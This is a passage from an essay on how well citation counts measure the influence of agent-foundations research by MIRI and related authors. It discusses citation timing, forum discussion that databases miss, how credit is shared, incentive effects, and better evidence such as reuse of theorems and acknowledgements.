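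The same may soon happen to the grain of truth result. In the forum post *New Paper on Reflective Oracles and Grain of Truth Problem*, Wyeth recommended that newcomers who had not read the 2016 paper should probably just read the 2025 one, because it was more complete and easier to follow. If they take this advice, the 2016 paper's citation count will grow more slowly even as more people use its main idea. Bibliometricians call this obliteration by incorporation. It happens most to results so well known that nobody cites a source, but in a small field it can also happen because researchers deliberately direct readers to a newer paper.

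### When the citations arrive

Bibliometricians use the term "sleeping beauties" for papers that attract almost no attention for years and then a great deal. None of these papers fits that description, but several received their most substantial known citations late. The grain of truth paper appeared in 2016, and the work that rebuilt it came nine years later. The 2014 preprint on FairBot became useful to people testing language models in 2025. An assessment covering only the first five years after publication would have missed both of these later uses.

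Cambridge recorded 3 citations for the Löb article in April 2024, before the Lean paper and *Parametric Open Source Games* existed. Both of these 2026 works cite the article, but they may be available only as preprints, which Crossref may not count, so the number on the journal's page could still be 3.

An article's citation rate depends on the starting date as much as on the date of the count. Riedel and Deibel pointed out that dating articles by publication makes it hard to judge whether one has many citations for its age, and gave "Cheating Death in Damascus" as their example. By November 2025, the article had averaged about 2.4 citations a year since its journal issue of May 2020, but 1.5 a year since April 2017, when the first version was already public.

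### Work that no database counts

Riedel and Deibel warned that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper, which they thought was a poor measure of its importance. They compared it to judging topics by how much people talk about them on Twitter. Citation counts are a poor measure even of discussion in agent foundations, because so much of it takes place on forums. In 2020, 161 of the 358 web items in their database were posts on the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. They described their selection of posts as haphazard, so the real number of relevant posts was certainly much higher. They suggested using comments and upvotes to find the notable ones.

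Some of these posts discuss the research in more depth than most journal citations do. *Attacking the Grain of Truth Problem* argued that any realistic guarantee about a machine that learns what people want by watching them would require solving the grain of truth problem. It also suggested improving on Leike and colleagues' result, in which players end up at a Nash equilibrium, by aiming for a subgame perfect equilibrium. In that kind of equilibrium, no player would want to change strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Google Scholar does not count the post as a citation of the paper.

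Forum posts also contain corrections. Wyeth noted an error in the proof of one theorem in his post about the 2025 paper and in the comments. Someone who found the paper through a citation database would have no reason to look there.

Unpublished work is even harder to account for. MIRI kept most of its new results private after 2018, so outsiders could not cite them, however good they were. A count of zero can mean that readers found a paper worthless, that they never heard of it, or that it was never released. Hicks and Wouters recommended judging an institution by its own mission. MIRI's staff wanted to make AI safe and said that academic papers were not their main aim, so a low count is only indirect evidence of whether they succeeded.

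### Totals for the whole field

The citation total for agent foundations depends heavily on whether it includes widely read borderline papers such as "Risks from Learned Optimization". It also combines very different kinds of work. In SciSpace's table of authors, Yudkowsky has 759 citations for 8 papers, an average of 95, while Garrabrant has 194 for 25 papers, an average of just under 8. Most of Yudkowsky's citations are probably to early essays on the risks of AI, which had a much wider readership than papers on logical induction. A combined total for the two authors would not accurately describe either kind of work.

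An organisation's citation count also depends on how credit for joint papers is shared. Riedel and Deibel divided each paper's citations equally among the safety organisations associated with it. If they associated the interruptibility paper with DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, each would get a third of its citations. MIRI's publication list includes the paper without dividing credit. Neither method is wrong, but a donor comparing organisations could get quite different results depending on which was used.

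Assessment can also change what researchers do. In the 1990s Australia distributed university research funding by a formula based largely on the number of papers each university published. By 2000 a refereed article was worth about 800 Australian dollars to the university. Hicks and Wouters report that Australia published more papers, but in less-cited journals, which suggested that quality had fallen. The critics who wanted donors to count MIRI's refereed papers had a sensible reason, but if much of MIRI's income had depended on that count, its researchers would have had an incentive to divide their results into more, smaller papers.

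### What a count can establish

If someone has checked the citing works, a citation count is good evidence of who noticed a result and when. The 13 citing works on PhilArchive show that academic philosophers with no ties to MIRI had read, or at least heard of, "Cheating Death in Damascus", and that citations continued until at least 2024. The names on SciSpace's page for the HOL paper show that it reached people who verify software for a living.

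Citation counts are much weaker evidence about whether a result is true. The grain of truth paper passed review in 2016 and had been cited before Wyeth and colleagues wrote that it had not fully proved what it claimed about Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem. Its citation count gave no sign of this gap. The best evidence for the bounded Löb theorem is the Lean proof, in which a computer has checked every step, and this evidence would be equally strong if nobody had ever cited the article.

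Citation counts also can't show whether anyone has used a result to build an AI system. A company could draw on safe interruptibility when training its models and never publish a paper about it, while a paper that cites the work in its introduction might not use it. No citing work described here reports using an agent foundations theorem in a deployed product. The best places to look for such use would be companies' technical reports and code, which citation databases cover poorly or not at all.

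Influence through people leaves even fewer traces. A student might choose a career after reading a MIRI paper, or a researcher might abandon an approach after talking with a MIRI researcher. Dewey's good opinion of MIRI's decision theory came from private discussions with philosophers. None of this would appear in a reference list, but it may be a large part of MIRI's effect, since the group spent much of its effort talking to people.

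### Better evidence

The Leiden Manifesto's first principle is that numbers should support expert judgement, not replace it. Following this principle is unusually practical for agent foundations because the citation counts are so small. At an hour each, one person could read all 13 works that cite "Cheating Death in Damascus" in two working days. Doing the same for a machine-learning paper with 5,000 citations would be impractical.

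The most useful thing to look for is reuse of a theorem, where the later proof would fail if the earlier theorem were false. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* seems to pass this test, since its agents consult reflective oracles and would make no sense if no such oracle existed. Most background mentions fail. The Lean paper also fails, because Duclaux and colleagues proved their own version of the bounded Löb theorem instead of relying on Critch's. The test therefore misses some of the most valuable work, so new proofs should also count, as should extensions of a definition, such as El Mhamdi and colleagues' extension of safe interruptibility.

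**Citation context** means the sentences around a reference, which usually show whether the cited work is being mentioned, used or disputed. An abstract is a poor substitute, because a philosopher might spend three pages on Death on Olympus without naming it there. If two people classified the same citations independently, comparing their answers would give some idea of how subjective the labels are.

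A paper's inclusion in a course syllabus or reading list is evidence that someone thought it worth a student's time. The organisers of the Cambridge reading group that listed the paper by Orseau and Armstrong wanted more people to know about existing AI research and eventually contribute to it. That group was voluntary, and the searches found no university syllabus that includes any of the seven papers. Many lecturers keep their syllabuses on private course websites, so this is only weak evidence that university courses don't assign the papers.

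Acknowledgements can reveal influence that happened in conversation, which citation counts miss. In the 2016 note that questioned whether Critch's theorem applied to real programs, Stevens thanked Miëtek Bak for persuading him that there might be a problem, and John Aspden for making Bak clarify the objection until Stevens understood it. Their worry was mistaken, but at least three people had argued about the details of a preprint within months of its release.

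Acknowledgements are biased because authors thank people out of politeness. They also thank those who helped them, so a paper's acknowledgements show who influenced its authors. Finding out whom MIRI's researchers influenced means searching other people's papers for their names, and the TARK programme would be a sensible place to start. According to dblp, Oesterheld wrote his 2023 TARK paper on bounded inductive rationality with Vincent Conitzer and Abram Demski, who also wrote "Embedded Agency" with Garrabrant. Demski was not an author of "Logical Induction", so if the 2023 paper cites it, a strict reading of the definitions would make that an in-field citation and not a self-citation. Demski's work with Garrabrant is better evidence of how the idea spread than either label.
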